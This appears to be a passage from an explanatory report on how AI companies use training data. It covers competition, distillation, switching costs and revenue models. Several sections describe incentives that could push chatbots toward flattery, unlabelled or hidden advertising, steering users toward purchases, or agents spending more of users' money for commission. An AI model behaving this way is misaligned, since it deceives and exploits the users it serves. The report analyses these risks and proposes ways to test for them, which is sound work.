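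Suppose instead that the company specialises in recently approved drugs, and the model knows the right interaction only 40% of the time. Six hundred demonstrations would teach it at most about 600 interactions, at $50 per interaction. A reference book that lists 5,000 interactions would cost $5,000 at HarperCollins' price, or $1 per interaction. The company should spend the $30,000 on six such books and have a model turn their entries into questions and answers for training. The books hold about 800,000 tokens, and a training pass over them costs less than 10 cents. Because advice on new drugs changes, the company should also ask for the right to let the model look up the current edition while it answers.

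## Judging whether data protects a service from competitors

Rivals can buy or commission most kinds of training data, but they can rarely buy the feedback of another service's users. Regulators therefore worry that the data flywheel, in which user data improves a service and the better service attracts more users, could give one company a lead that no rival can overcome. An article in the Network Law Review, which introduces a paper by Thibault Schrepel and Sandy Pentland, describes this loop for chatbots and image generators, then qualifies it. *Contested Ground* (2025), a report from the consultancy Charles River Associates, describes how similar loops made older online platforms hard to displace, even for competitors with better products.

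For such a lead to last, the data has to improve the product in a way users care about, and more data has to keep improving it even when the company already has a lot. Rivals must also be unable to get equivalent data elsewhere or to copy the improvements. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, give examples of products that fail these conditions. Smart TVs record what people watch, but buyers care more about the picture than about recommendations. Thermostats learn a household's habits so quickly that Nest, which made the first smart one, now has several strong competitors. VAAK, a Tokyo start-up, trained its software to spot shoplifters using 100,000 hours of shop video, but other start-ups can get similar video. If users' data inspires a visible software feature, a rival can copy the feature without the data.

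### When an entrant with less data can win

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models an incumbent and an entrant that compete over many periods. Each firm's product has a basic value plus an added value that grows, up to a maximum, as the firm learns from its customers. In each period, all customers choose the firm that offers them more for their money. A firm may sell below cost for a while because the data from those customers makes its product more valuable later.

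The entrant wins if its basic value exceeds the incumbent's by at least *L*(incumbent) − *L*(entrant), where

*L* = (1 − δ) × (*f*₀ + δ*f*₁ + δ²*f*₂ + …).

Here *f*₀ is the value of the firm's learning now, *f*₁ is its value after one more period of sales, and so on. *L* is a weighted average of these values if the firm keeps winning, and the discount factor δ gives later periods less weight.

Suppose δ is 0.9 and the incumbent has learned all it can, which makes its service worth $10 a year more to each user. The entrant starts with no data.

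| How the entrant learns | Value of learning in years 1, 2 and 3 | *L* | Extra basic value it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickly, reaching $10 in year 3 | $0, $8, $10 | $8.82 | $1.18 |
| Slowly, gaining $1 a year for ten years | $0, $1, $2 | $5.86 | $4.14 |

If returns to additional data flatten early, an entrant with a $10 disadvantage from having less data can win with a product that is only $1.18 better in other ways. It has to make up the remaining $8.82 with a lower price in the first year, so it needs investors who will fund the discount.

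Free services leave less room for discounts. Hagiu and Wright show that if both prices are stuck at zero, customers compare only what they get today, and this entrant would need a product that is a full $10 better. An entrant can still offer more generous free use, which is a kind of discount. The model also assumes that everyone knows both firms' learning curves and that one firm gets all the customers, neither of which is true of chatbots.

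In this model, forcing an incumbent to share its data, as a court has ordered Google to do with some of its click data, doesn't always help consumers. An entrant that expects to receive the data soon has less reason to attract customers with low prices now. Consumers can lose overall if the entrant's product is good enough that it would otherwise have discounted heavily, but not good enough to win.

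### How a lead shrinks

Suppose a service's error rate is proportional to *n*^(−0.1), where *n* is the number of useful reactions it has collected from users. Collecting ten times as many reactions cuts the error by about 21%, since 10^(−0.1) is about 0.794. Halving the error takes 1,024 times as many reactions.

Some errors will remain no matter how many reactions the service collects, for example because the model never learned the relevant fact. The table compares a service that can eventually remove all its errors with one whose error rate can't fall below 10%. It shows each service's lead over a rival with a tenth of the data.

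| Reactions | Error, no floor | Lead | Error, 10% floor | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20.0% | – | 20.0% | – |
| 10 million | 15.9% | 4.1 points | 17.9% | 2.1 points |
| 100 million | 12.6% | 3.3 points | 16.3% | 1.6 points |
| 1 billion | 10.0% | 2.6 points | 15.0% | 1.3 points |

With the floor, the service with a billion reactions gives a good answer 85.0% of the time, compared with 83.7% for its rival with 100 million. Few users would notice the gap, and the rival could probably close it with a better training method.

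These numbers are invented. In some products, a small gap can matter a great deal. Hagiu and Wright give the example of software that warns drivers of collisions. A moderate amount of driving data might make it 90% accurate, but it needs the last few percent to be safe, and those take far more data. A chatbot that advises on drug interactions is closer to this case than one that writes birthday messages.

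The age of the data also matters. If traffic is steady and user reactions lose half their value every three months, ten years of logs are worth about as much as 4.3 months of reactions that haven't aged. An entrant with the same traffic would have 94% of the incumbent's useful data within a year. An entrant stuck at a tenth of the traffic would never catch up, so the incumbent's current users protect it, rather than its archive.

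A company that claims a data advantage can test the claim by training the same model on a random tenth of its data. If the product is hardly worse, a rival needs only a tenth as much data to come close.

### The dispute over data as a barrier to entry

Manne and Auer (2024), in *From Data Myths to Data Reality*, argue that the history of chatbots contradicts the theory that data protects a service from competitors. They think having enough data matters much more than having the most. Google had been at the forefront of AI for years, and Meta had arguably the largest collection of real chats in the world, yet OpenAI had the first big success. Google itself had overtaken Yahoo despite starting with far fewer users.

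Abbott and Marar, in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, add that entrants can raise capital and then license, buy or scrape what they need. Owners have a reason to sell to several developers, as suppliers of expert tasks do. They also think the right data matters more than the amount. For facial recognition in a large American city, they would expect 100,000 varied faces to work better than a million faces of one sex or race. (Manne and Auer wrote for the International Center for Law & Economics, and Abbott and Marar are at the Mercatus Center. Both organisations generally favour light regulation.)

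OpenAI's success shows that a start-up could enter without a platform's data. It is weaker evidence about whether more users make a chatbot better and a better chatbot attracts more users, because in 2022 nobody had a large log of people talking to a capable assistant. Meta's chats were mostly between friends. The founder of x.ai, which made an AI agent for arranging meetings, said that Google's huge store of emails and calendars likewise contained no examples of people negotiating with an agent.

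ChatGPT's position after it had collected its conversations is a better test. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that by November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 in users' votes. Elon Musk's xAI ranked third among developers within 17 months of its founding. Yet Abbott and Marar put ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market at 61.3% in December 2025, compared with 14.6% for Google's Gemini. ChatGPT still had most of the users even though many rivals had caught up with the model that first gave it a clear lead, which suggests that habit and a familiar name protected it more than its data did.

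Radsch argues that a large company also controls how new data is created and who may use it, so asking only who owns which dataset misses much of the problem. Google, for example, can draw on data from 15 services with more than 500 million users each. It trains models on YouTube videos but has told other companies that doing so breaks YouTube's terms. X passed its users' posts to xAI while restricting outsiders' access. These examples show that rivals can't get some data at any price, but not that they need it. OpenAI evidently competed without owning a video site or a social network.

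Marty and Warin (2025), in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, think data and computing together create the barrier to competitors. ChatGPT quickly reached 100 million users, which gave it feedback that smaller chatbots lacked, and only a few companies could afford the computing to make full use of such data. They cite a study that found data centres suitable for AI in only 33 countries, 24 of which could train a full-scale model. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek came close to the leaders with less computing. Marty and Warin accept this as evidence that clever design lowers the barrier, but not that it removes it.

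They also say that ten times more data or computing gives disproportionate improvements. The scaling laws they cite imply a pattern closer to the table above, where each tenfold increase helps less than the one before. But a small gain can still keep entrants out if it costs billions of dollars and most customers insist on the best model.

### Large fixed costs and short leads

A big service has an advantage even if it never trains on its users' conversations, because it can spread the cost of developing a model over more users. A model that costs $1 billion to develop costs $10 per user for a service with 100 million users and $100 per user for one with 10 million. Korinek and Vipra consider such economies of scale a stronger force towards concentration than user data, which they say is not the main source of improvements in quality. They cite an estimate that spending on computing for leading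 models has roughly tripled each year. Unless revenue grows as fast, the market will support fewer and fewer developers. A laboratory with a better model can also use it to speed up work on the next one, even without any users.

So far, these advantages haven't made individual models' leads last. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of text. After its launch period, a typical leading model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks and about 96% within a year. Newer models from rivals took around four-fifths of the lost share. (The market was growing very fast, so revenue in dollars fell much less.)

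How quickly a leading model loses share depends on what it is used for. In programming, a leading model's share halved in about nine weeks. In role-play this took seven months, and in translation the share did not decline. What a developer carries over into its next models also lasts longer, losing roughly 40–50% of its value a year. This presumably includes private data and training methods, so they should be worth more than any one model trained with them.

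OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch models, and its figures leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and consumer apps such as ChatGPT. The figures show that a model's quality does little to protect it when customers can easily leave. Most ChatGPT users have probably never systematically compared it with its competitors.

### Why a developer might open its model

A developer can release its model's parameters, or weights, so that others can run and adapt it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows when this could be profitable, even though it seems to give away the developer's advantage. In the paper's theoretical model, a company builds a product on an incumbent's model, and an entrant offers an alternative in the next period. The more the company uses the incumbent's model, the better it understands how to adapt it, which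 makes switching less attractive. Xu, Wang and colleagues call this a data flywheel, although it comes from the company's growing knowledge of how to adapt the model rather than from improvements to the model itself.

Openness makes the incumbent's model cheaper to adapt, but it also helps the entrant learn. If the two developers charge the same fee and are equally open in the second period, the company's adaptation cost is proportional to 1/(1 + experience) if it stays with the incumbent and 1/(1 + first-period openness) if it switches to the entrant. Suppose the incumbent sets openness at 1 and the company gains experience worth 0.5. Staying costs 0.67 and switching costs 0.50, so the company switches. If the incumbent had limited openness to 0.3, the company would have used the model less and gained experience worth only 0.33, but it would have stayed, because staying would cost 0.75 and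 switching 0.77.

The incumbent's best choice depends on how strongly experience ties the company to its model:

| Strength of the tie | Openness | Fee | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | High | High | Earn money now and give up the later market |
| Medium | Restricted | Varies | Slow the entrant down |
| Strong | High | Low | Build up experience and keep the later market |

A developer that gives its model away may therefore have either a very weak hold on its customers or a very strong one. Xu and colleagues warn that when the hold is strong, a legal duty to be fully open could backfire, because the incumbent might raise its fee and stop competing for future business, which would make products worse. They have not tested this on real companies.

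### Copying a model through its answers

A rival that can't get the data may still be able to copy much of what a model learned from it. In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a stronger model and trains its own on the replies. If pharmacists have trained the stronger model to check for kidney disease before recommending ibuprofen, a model trained on enough replies that include this check will learn to do it too.

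Distillation can be very cheap. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per reply and $15 per million tokens, the replies would cost $240,000 at list price, or $2.4 million if they were ten times as long. By comparison, developers paid Mercor alone about $560 million for expert work in the first half of 2026. Distillation won't transfer everything developers gained from that spending, but at these prices it can be good value even if it transfers only a small part.

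OpenAI had already said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. The accusations grew more serious in 2026:

- In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign it had seen. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) later put one Alibaba operation at 151 million exchanges.
- On 8 September, three US security agencies named six Chinese firms. The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) calls distillation the core of these firms' development strategy and says it saved them time and money.
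- On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, reported the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to hold back China's progress and said that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate and says that laboratories routinely use it on their own models, but it accuses these firms of using fake accounts and breaking its terms. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026)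 reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to restrict Chinese models.

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much they helped the accused firms. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. The accused firms also have strong engineers, so they would probably have made some of the same progress without distillation.

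Distillation also has limits. The rival has to wait until the stronger model is available, and it gets the model's replies but not users' reactions to them. The original developer can also close suspicious accounts. Martindale thinks direct attacks may be fairly simple to stop, but purchases of conversations from third parties are much harder to prevent because the customers who supplied them may be genuine.

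Rivals don't even need to distil a model if a comparable one is free to download. In the ranking that Korinek and Vipra use, one model's chance of beating another in a user's vote is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where *d* is its lead in points. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 scored 1267 and the original GPT-4 scored 1186, so users would prefer Llama about 61% of the time. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023 and Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so it took at most 16 months for an open model to pass it. By November 2024 OpenAI's best model scored 1340 and would beat Llama about 60% of the time. A developer at the frontier can stay ahead, but it has to keep paying for new data and training. An entrant such as the pharmacists' service in the previous section can start from an open model and spend its money on its own specialism.

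### Memory as a switching cost

Many chatbots now store facts about their users. If a chatbot has stored that someone takes lisinopril, it can warn them about ibuprofen even when they forget to mention their prescription. A rival with a better model might not give that warning until the user mentions the prescription. The stored fact makes the service more useful to that person without improving the model for anyone else.

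Hagiu and Wright call this within-user learning. In across-user learning, one customer's data improves the product for others. Memory helps a service keep customers but gives it no advantage with people who have never used it. In their model, within-user learning is also less profitable than across-user learning that adds the same value, because customers who expect leaving to become harder demand a better deal at the start.

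A service is harder to compete with if it both improves its model with data from all its users and remembers each user. Because memory makes people reluctant to leave, newcomers want to join the service they expect others to choose, since its model will improve most. Hagiu and Wright find that this can favour the incumbent even when both services are free and customers can switch at any time.

The longer it takes to replace what a service remembers about a user, the more that memory protects the service from competitors. Suppose a rival's better model is worth $2 a month to a user, but re-entering everything the old service had stored takes an hour, which the user values at $20. The benefit of switching takes ten months to make up for that hour, and by then another model may be better still. If transferring the memory takes three minutes, the user loses $1 worth of time and makes it up in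 about two weeks.

Some of what a chatbot knows about a user is easy to move to a competitor. The user can ask the chatbot to list this information, then paste the list into another chatbot. Medicines, family members' names and a preference for short answers can all be transferred this way. Years of conversations are harder to summarise, and a preference that the service has inferred from behaviour may not exist as text at all. A work assistant may also depend on connections to a company's files and software, which someone would have to set up again.

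Portability, the ability to take one's data to another service, lowers this barrier to switching without handing over what the first service learned from its other users. It should therefore discourage investment in better models less than a duty to share training data would. Marty and Warin note that the European Union's Digital Markets Act and Data Act already impose some duties of this kind. EU data protection law also gives people a right to take data they have provided, which should include what they typed into a chatbot but generally not what the service inferred from it. A user who switches may therefore get a full transcript of every conversation but still have to tell the new service that they prefer short answers.

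## How subscriptions, usage fees and advertising change the use of data

A chatbot that remembers its users can keep them for longer, but whether the company gains when they chat more depends on how it charges. When someone opens another page on a social network, the service mostly looks up and ranks stored posts, which costs very little. A language model has to run once for every token it writes, so a 500-token answer takes 500 runs of a model with billions of parameters.

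The table shows how another hour of use changes profit under different ways of charging, assuming 20 exchanges an hour (one message and one answer each) and a computing cost of one cent per exchange.

| How the service earns money | Assumption | Extra revenue | Extra cost | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | The user has already paid | 0 | 20 cents | −20 cents |
| Fee per token | 1.8 cents per exchange | 36 cents | 20 cents | +16 cents |
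| Advertising in a chatbot | 5 ads at 2 cents each | 10 cents | 20 cents | −10 cents |
| Commission on purchases | 10% chance of a $60 purchase, 3% commission | 18 cents | 20 cents | −2 cents |
| Advertising in a social feed | 20 ads at 2 cents each | 40 cents | 1 cent | +39 cents |

On these assumptions, a subscriber who pays $20 a month becomes unprofitable after 2,000 exchanges in a month, or about 67 a day. A chatbot funded by advertising gains from more use only if each exchange brings in more than it costs. Each exchange here brings in half a cent, so reducing its cost to a fifth of a cent would turn the 10-cent loss into a 6-cent profit.

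A company paid by commission earns the same amount from a sale however long the conversation takes. If its assistant finds the right shoes in three exchanges instead of 60, the company still earns $1.80 and spends 57 cents less on computing.

### What the figures look like in late 2026

Developers rarely publish what an answer costs them, but Anthropic's stock-market filing allows a rough estimate. According to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*, Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026 and had revenue of $33.2 billion, which works out to 57 cents spent per dollar of revenue. The next table applies this ratio to Anthropic's list prices to estimate the cost of an exchange in which the model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500.

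| Model | List price per exchange | Estimated cost | Exchanges that use up $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9 cents | 0.5 cents | 3,900 |
| Opus 5.5 | 1.8 cents | 1.0 cents | 2,000 |
| Fable 5.1 | 4.5 cents | 2.5 cents | 790 |

One cent is therefore a reasonable guess for a strong model. It is probably too high, because the $18.8 billion includes more than the cost of serving customers, and Anthropic charges less for text that the model has already processed.

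Agent use affects cost more than the choice of model does. A long coding job in which Opus writes 100,000 tokens costs about $1.13 by the same method, not counting anything it reads. About 18 such jobs would use up a $20 subscription, which is why subscriptions have usage limits. Anthropic also sells plans at $100 and $200 a month with higher limits and charges for use beyond them, so its "flat" fee works more like prepaid usage. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an interviewee, Rolfes, expects subscriptions to disappear. Usage fees already provide 79% of Anthropic's revenue, and subscriptions the other 21%.

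OpenAI has a wider mix of revenue sources, and its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising, consumer subscriptions, business products and usage fees. Advertising, the newest of these, reached $1 billion in annualized revenue at the end of August. In early December, the company's finance chief said the figure had been $2 billion before the holidays and reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The higher figure may not last, since it follows one of the busiest shopping days of the year.

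ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). Advertising revenue of $2 billion a year is about 14 cents per user per month, which pays for 14 exchanges at one cent each, or 140 at a tenth of a cent. Many users never see an ad, so the average for those who do is higher, but advertising probably doesn't yet cover the cost of serving a heavy free user unless OpenAI uses a very cheap model.

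OpenAI lets free users turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and lose features such as image generation. Users who keep the ads still have message limits. These limits also suggest that each extra message may not reliably earn more than it costs, although they push people towards paid plans and ration scarce computing capacity too.

More chatting doesn't automatically produce more advertising revenue either. OpenAI has signed deals with two advertising-technology companies to fill unused space, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. While some space goes unsold, another hour of chat may just create more unsold space. Some advertising agencies have also complained of poor results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). But demand is rising. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More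 Countries* reports more than 100,000 advertisers in October, up from 20,000 in late August.

### Using conversations to choose advertisements

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. They appear below answers on the Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. The more expensive personal plans and the business plans have no ads.

ChatGPT's advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which it uses to look for matching ads. A language model trained for this task also uses the chat to suggest candidate ads. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the advertising system runs separately from the system that writes the answer, so a fault in one doesn't delay the other.

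OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* sets out which data the system uses:

| Data | Does OpenAI use it to choose ads? |
|---|---|
| The current conversation, language and general location | Yes |
| Past chats, memory and reactions to earlier ads | Only with personalisation turned on |
| Temporary chats | No ads appear in them |
| Chats about health, mental health or politics | No ads appear near them |

So a question about lisinopril and ibuprofen costs OpenAI computing and earns it nothing from advertising.

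OpenAI says that advertisers never receive chats, memories, names or email addresses, only totals such as views and clicks. Advertisers can send purchase data to OpenAI, which lets a system learn which ads lead to sales, not just which ones people click. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* notes that the policy doesn't specify which kinds of purchase data OpenAI receives. According to The Keyword, OpenAI also sends limited user identifiers to advertising partners, as Google and Meta do.

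These rules can change. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said at the launch that if several advertisers matched a conversation, the most relevant ad would appear first. The company's current help page lists advertisers' bids as a factor too.

In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the posts and ads they see on its other services, such as Facebook and Instagram. Somebody who chats about hiking might then see ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, health, politics, sexual orientation or several other sensitive subjects to choose ads. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

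A conversation with Meta's chatbot can therefore earn back its computing cost without containing any ads. Suppose a user sees 1,000 ads a month in a feed, and Meta earns one cent from each. If an hour of chat makes those ads just 2% more valuable, Meta earns an extra 20 cents, which covers the computing cost in the earlier example. But Meta can learn that someone wants boots in less than an hour, so it gains most from conversations that reveal something new, and long ones on the same subject add little.

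### Does advertising lead to training for engagement?

Placing an ad under a finished answer doesn't change the answer. The more serious worry is that a company will let advertisers influence the recommendations in an answer, or will train the model to favour whatever behaviour brings in advertising revenue.

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states that ads don't influence answers, that the company does not "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and that it puts users' trust ahead of revenue. Anthropic ran a Super Bowl campaign pledging to keep Claude free of ads.

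Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI as the test began, argued in *The New York Times* that the first ads would probably follow the company's principles. Her concern was that a growing advertising business would give OpenAI strong reasons to override them later. Battelle (2026), in *Again, What About the AI Ads?*, refers to a promise of $100 billion in advertising revenue by 2030. With today's audience, that would be about $83 per user per year, compared with less than $3 now. A company under pressure to multiply its advertising revenue by more than 30 may behave differently from one running a pilot. (Battelle also doubts that the target fits with OpenAI's shift towards paid agents for office work.)

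Outsiders can't check the promise directly. Fastline Marketing Group's *Understanding the difference between a policy commitment and a technical guarantee* points out that there is no public audit or independent review of whether the advertising and answering systems are separate. Even if they were completely separate, that would not show how OpenAI trains the answering model.

The history of these products partly supports the critics. Meta, which depends on advertising, trained chatbots on users' reactions, and Bing earned more when a bug made its results worse. But OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update more than nine months before it showed any ads, and Cursor, which sells a coding tool, trains on its users' reactions. Companies can therefore train on approval or engagement without selling ads. It is harder to say whether advertising makes such training more likely, because the companies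 also differ in many other ways.

OpenAI's promise about time spent also doesn't cover return visits, the number of messages or thumbs-up ratings, any of which could push a model towards pleasing people. A short chat about hotels is worth more to advertisers than two hours of philosophy, so a company may be more tempted to steer people towards shopping than to keep them chatting. A model that learned to end its travel answers with "Shall I compare some hotels?" would create more places for ads, even if no advertiser had any say in the answer.

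In March, OpenAI reported that ads had had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them. That is mildly reassuring about labelled ads below an answer, but it would be much weaker evidence about hidden influence, which people are bad at noticing. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang and colleagues had 179 people use a chatbot whose answers contained no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. Participants struggled to spot the unlabelled ads and rated the responses containing them higher, but found the ads manipulative once they knew about them. A developer that trained on such ratings could unintentionally reward hidden advertising.

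An outsider could test for some kinds of advertising influence by putting the same shopping questions to free accounts with and without ads, and comparing how often the answers name an advertiser. About 800 answers from each group would measure the difference to within 5 percentage points. This comparison wouldn't detect a bias introduced in training if both groups use the same model. To detect that bias, the tester would have to repeat the questions with each new version of the model and watch for a drift towards brands, shopping suggestions or longer chats.

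### Commissions and purchasing agents

Commissions give a company a more direct reason to change its recommendations. When OpenAI launched a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it planned to charge merchants a small fee on each sale. Suppose an agent can buy its user a pair of shoes for $95 from a shop that pays a 2% commission, or a similar pair for $100 from a shop that pays 5%. The company earns $1.90 from the cheaper pair and $5 from the more expensive one. If it trained the agent on commission earned, the agent would learn to spend more of its user's money. Charging every merchant the same rate would remove most of the difference, though the company would still earn slightly more from the more expensive pair.

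OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes a test of "Sponsored Agents", in which a user who clicks on an ad can start talking to an agent that a business has paid for. ChatGPT's own answer can stay independent of the advertiser, but the agent speaks for a seller, so the user needs to know which of the two is giving advice.

### What subscriptions and usage fees reward

With a flat subscription, a company earns more when subscribers stay longer and less when they send more messages. For example, a subscriber might pay $20 a month and send 300 messages, which cost the company $3. If the share of such subscribers who cancel each month falls from 5% to 4%, the average subscription lasts 25 months instead of 20, and the company earns another $85 per subscriber.

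A company can earn that loyalty through usefulness or flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people were more willing to return to the chatbot that agreed with them. An ad-free chatbot therefore needs the same checks for sycophancy as one with ads.

A developer that charges usage fees earns more when its model writes more. If an agent takes twice as many steps to fix a bug, the customer pays about twice as much. Business customers can compare what suppliers charge for a finished job and switch, which limits how much a developer can gain from longer output. An individual who gets a long answer to a simple question is less likely to work out what the extra words cost.

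### Why businesses pay for a promise not to train

A law firm that pastes a client's contract into a chatbot may be breaking its duty of confidentiality if the developer trains on the text. A manufacturer may worry that competitors will learn its methods from a future model. Such customers are paying partly to keep their data out of training.

Some customers also worry that the model developer will become a competitor. According to Sacra, the legal software company Spellbook shifted much of its model spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a product that reviews contracts. A developer that promises not to train on a customer's data can still enter that customer's market, but it can't use the data to train models for the competing product.

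How long a developer stores data can matter, as well as whether it trains on that data. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions data-retention issues with Anthropic's Fable model among several reasons for the company's slower third-quarter growth. The other reasons include the poor reception of some of its models, so it is hard to tell how much the retention issues contributed.

In return for business from enterprise customers, the developer gives up training on the corrections that professionals make to its model's answers. According to Morningstar's article, these customers provide roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, so by default the company can train mainly on conversations with the people who provide the rest.

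Revenue from large customers makes up for not training on their traffic. About 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, for a total of $26.1 billion, or an average of about $2.2 million each. Ooak pays at most $1 million for a company's work records, so losing an average large customer to train on its traffic would cost more than buying records from a willing company. Bought records don't include reactions to Claude's answers, though, so Anthropic would still have to pay experts for those or ask some customers to opt in, perhaps in exchange for a discount.
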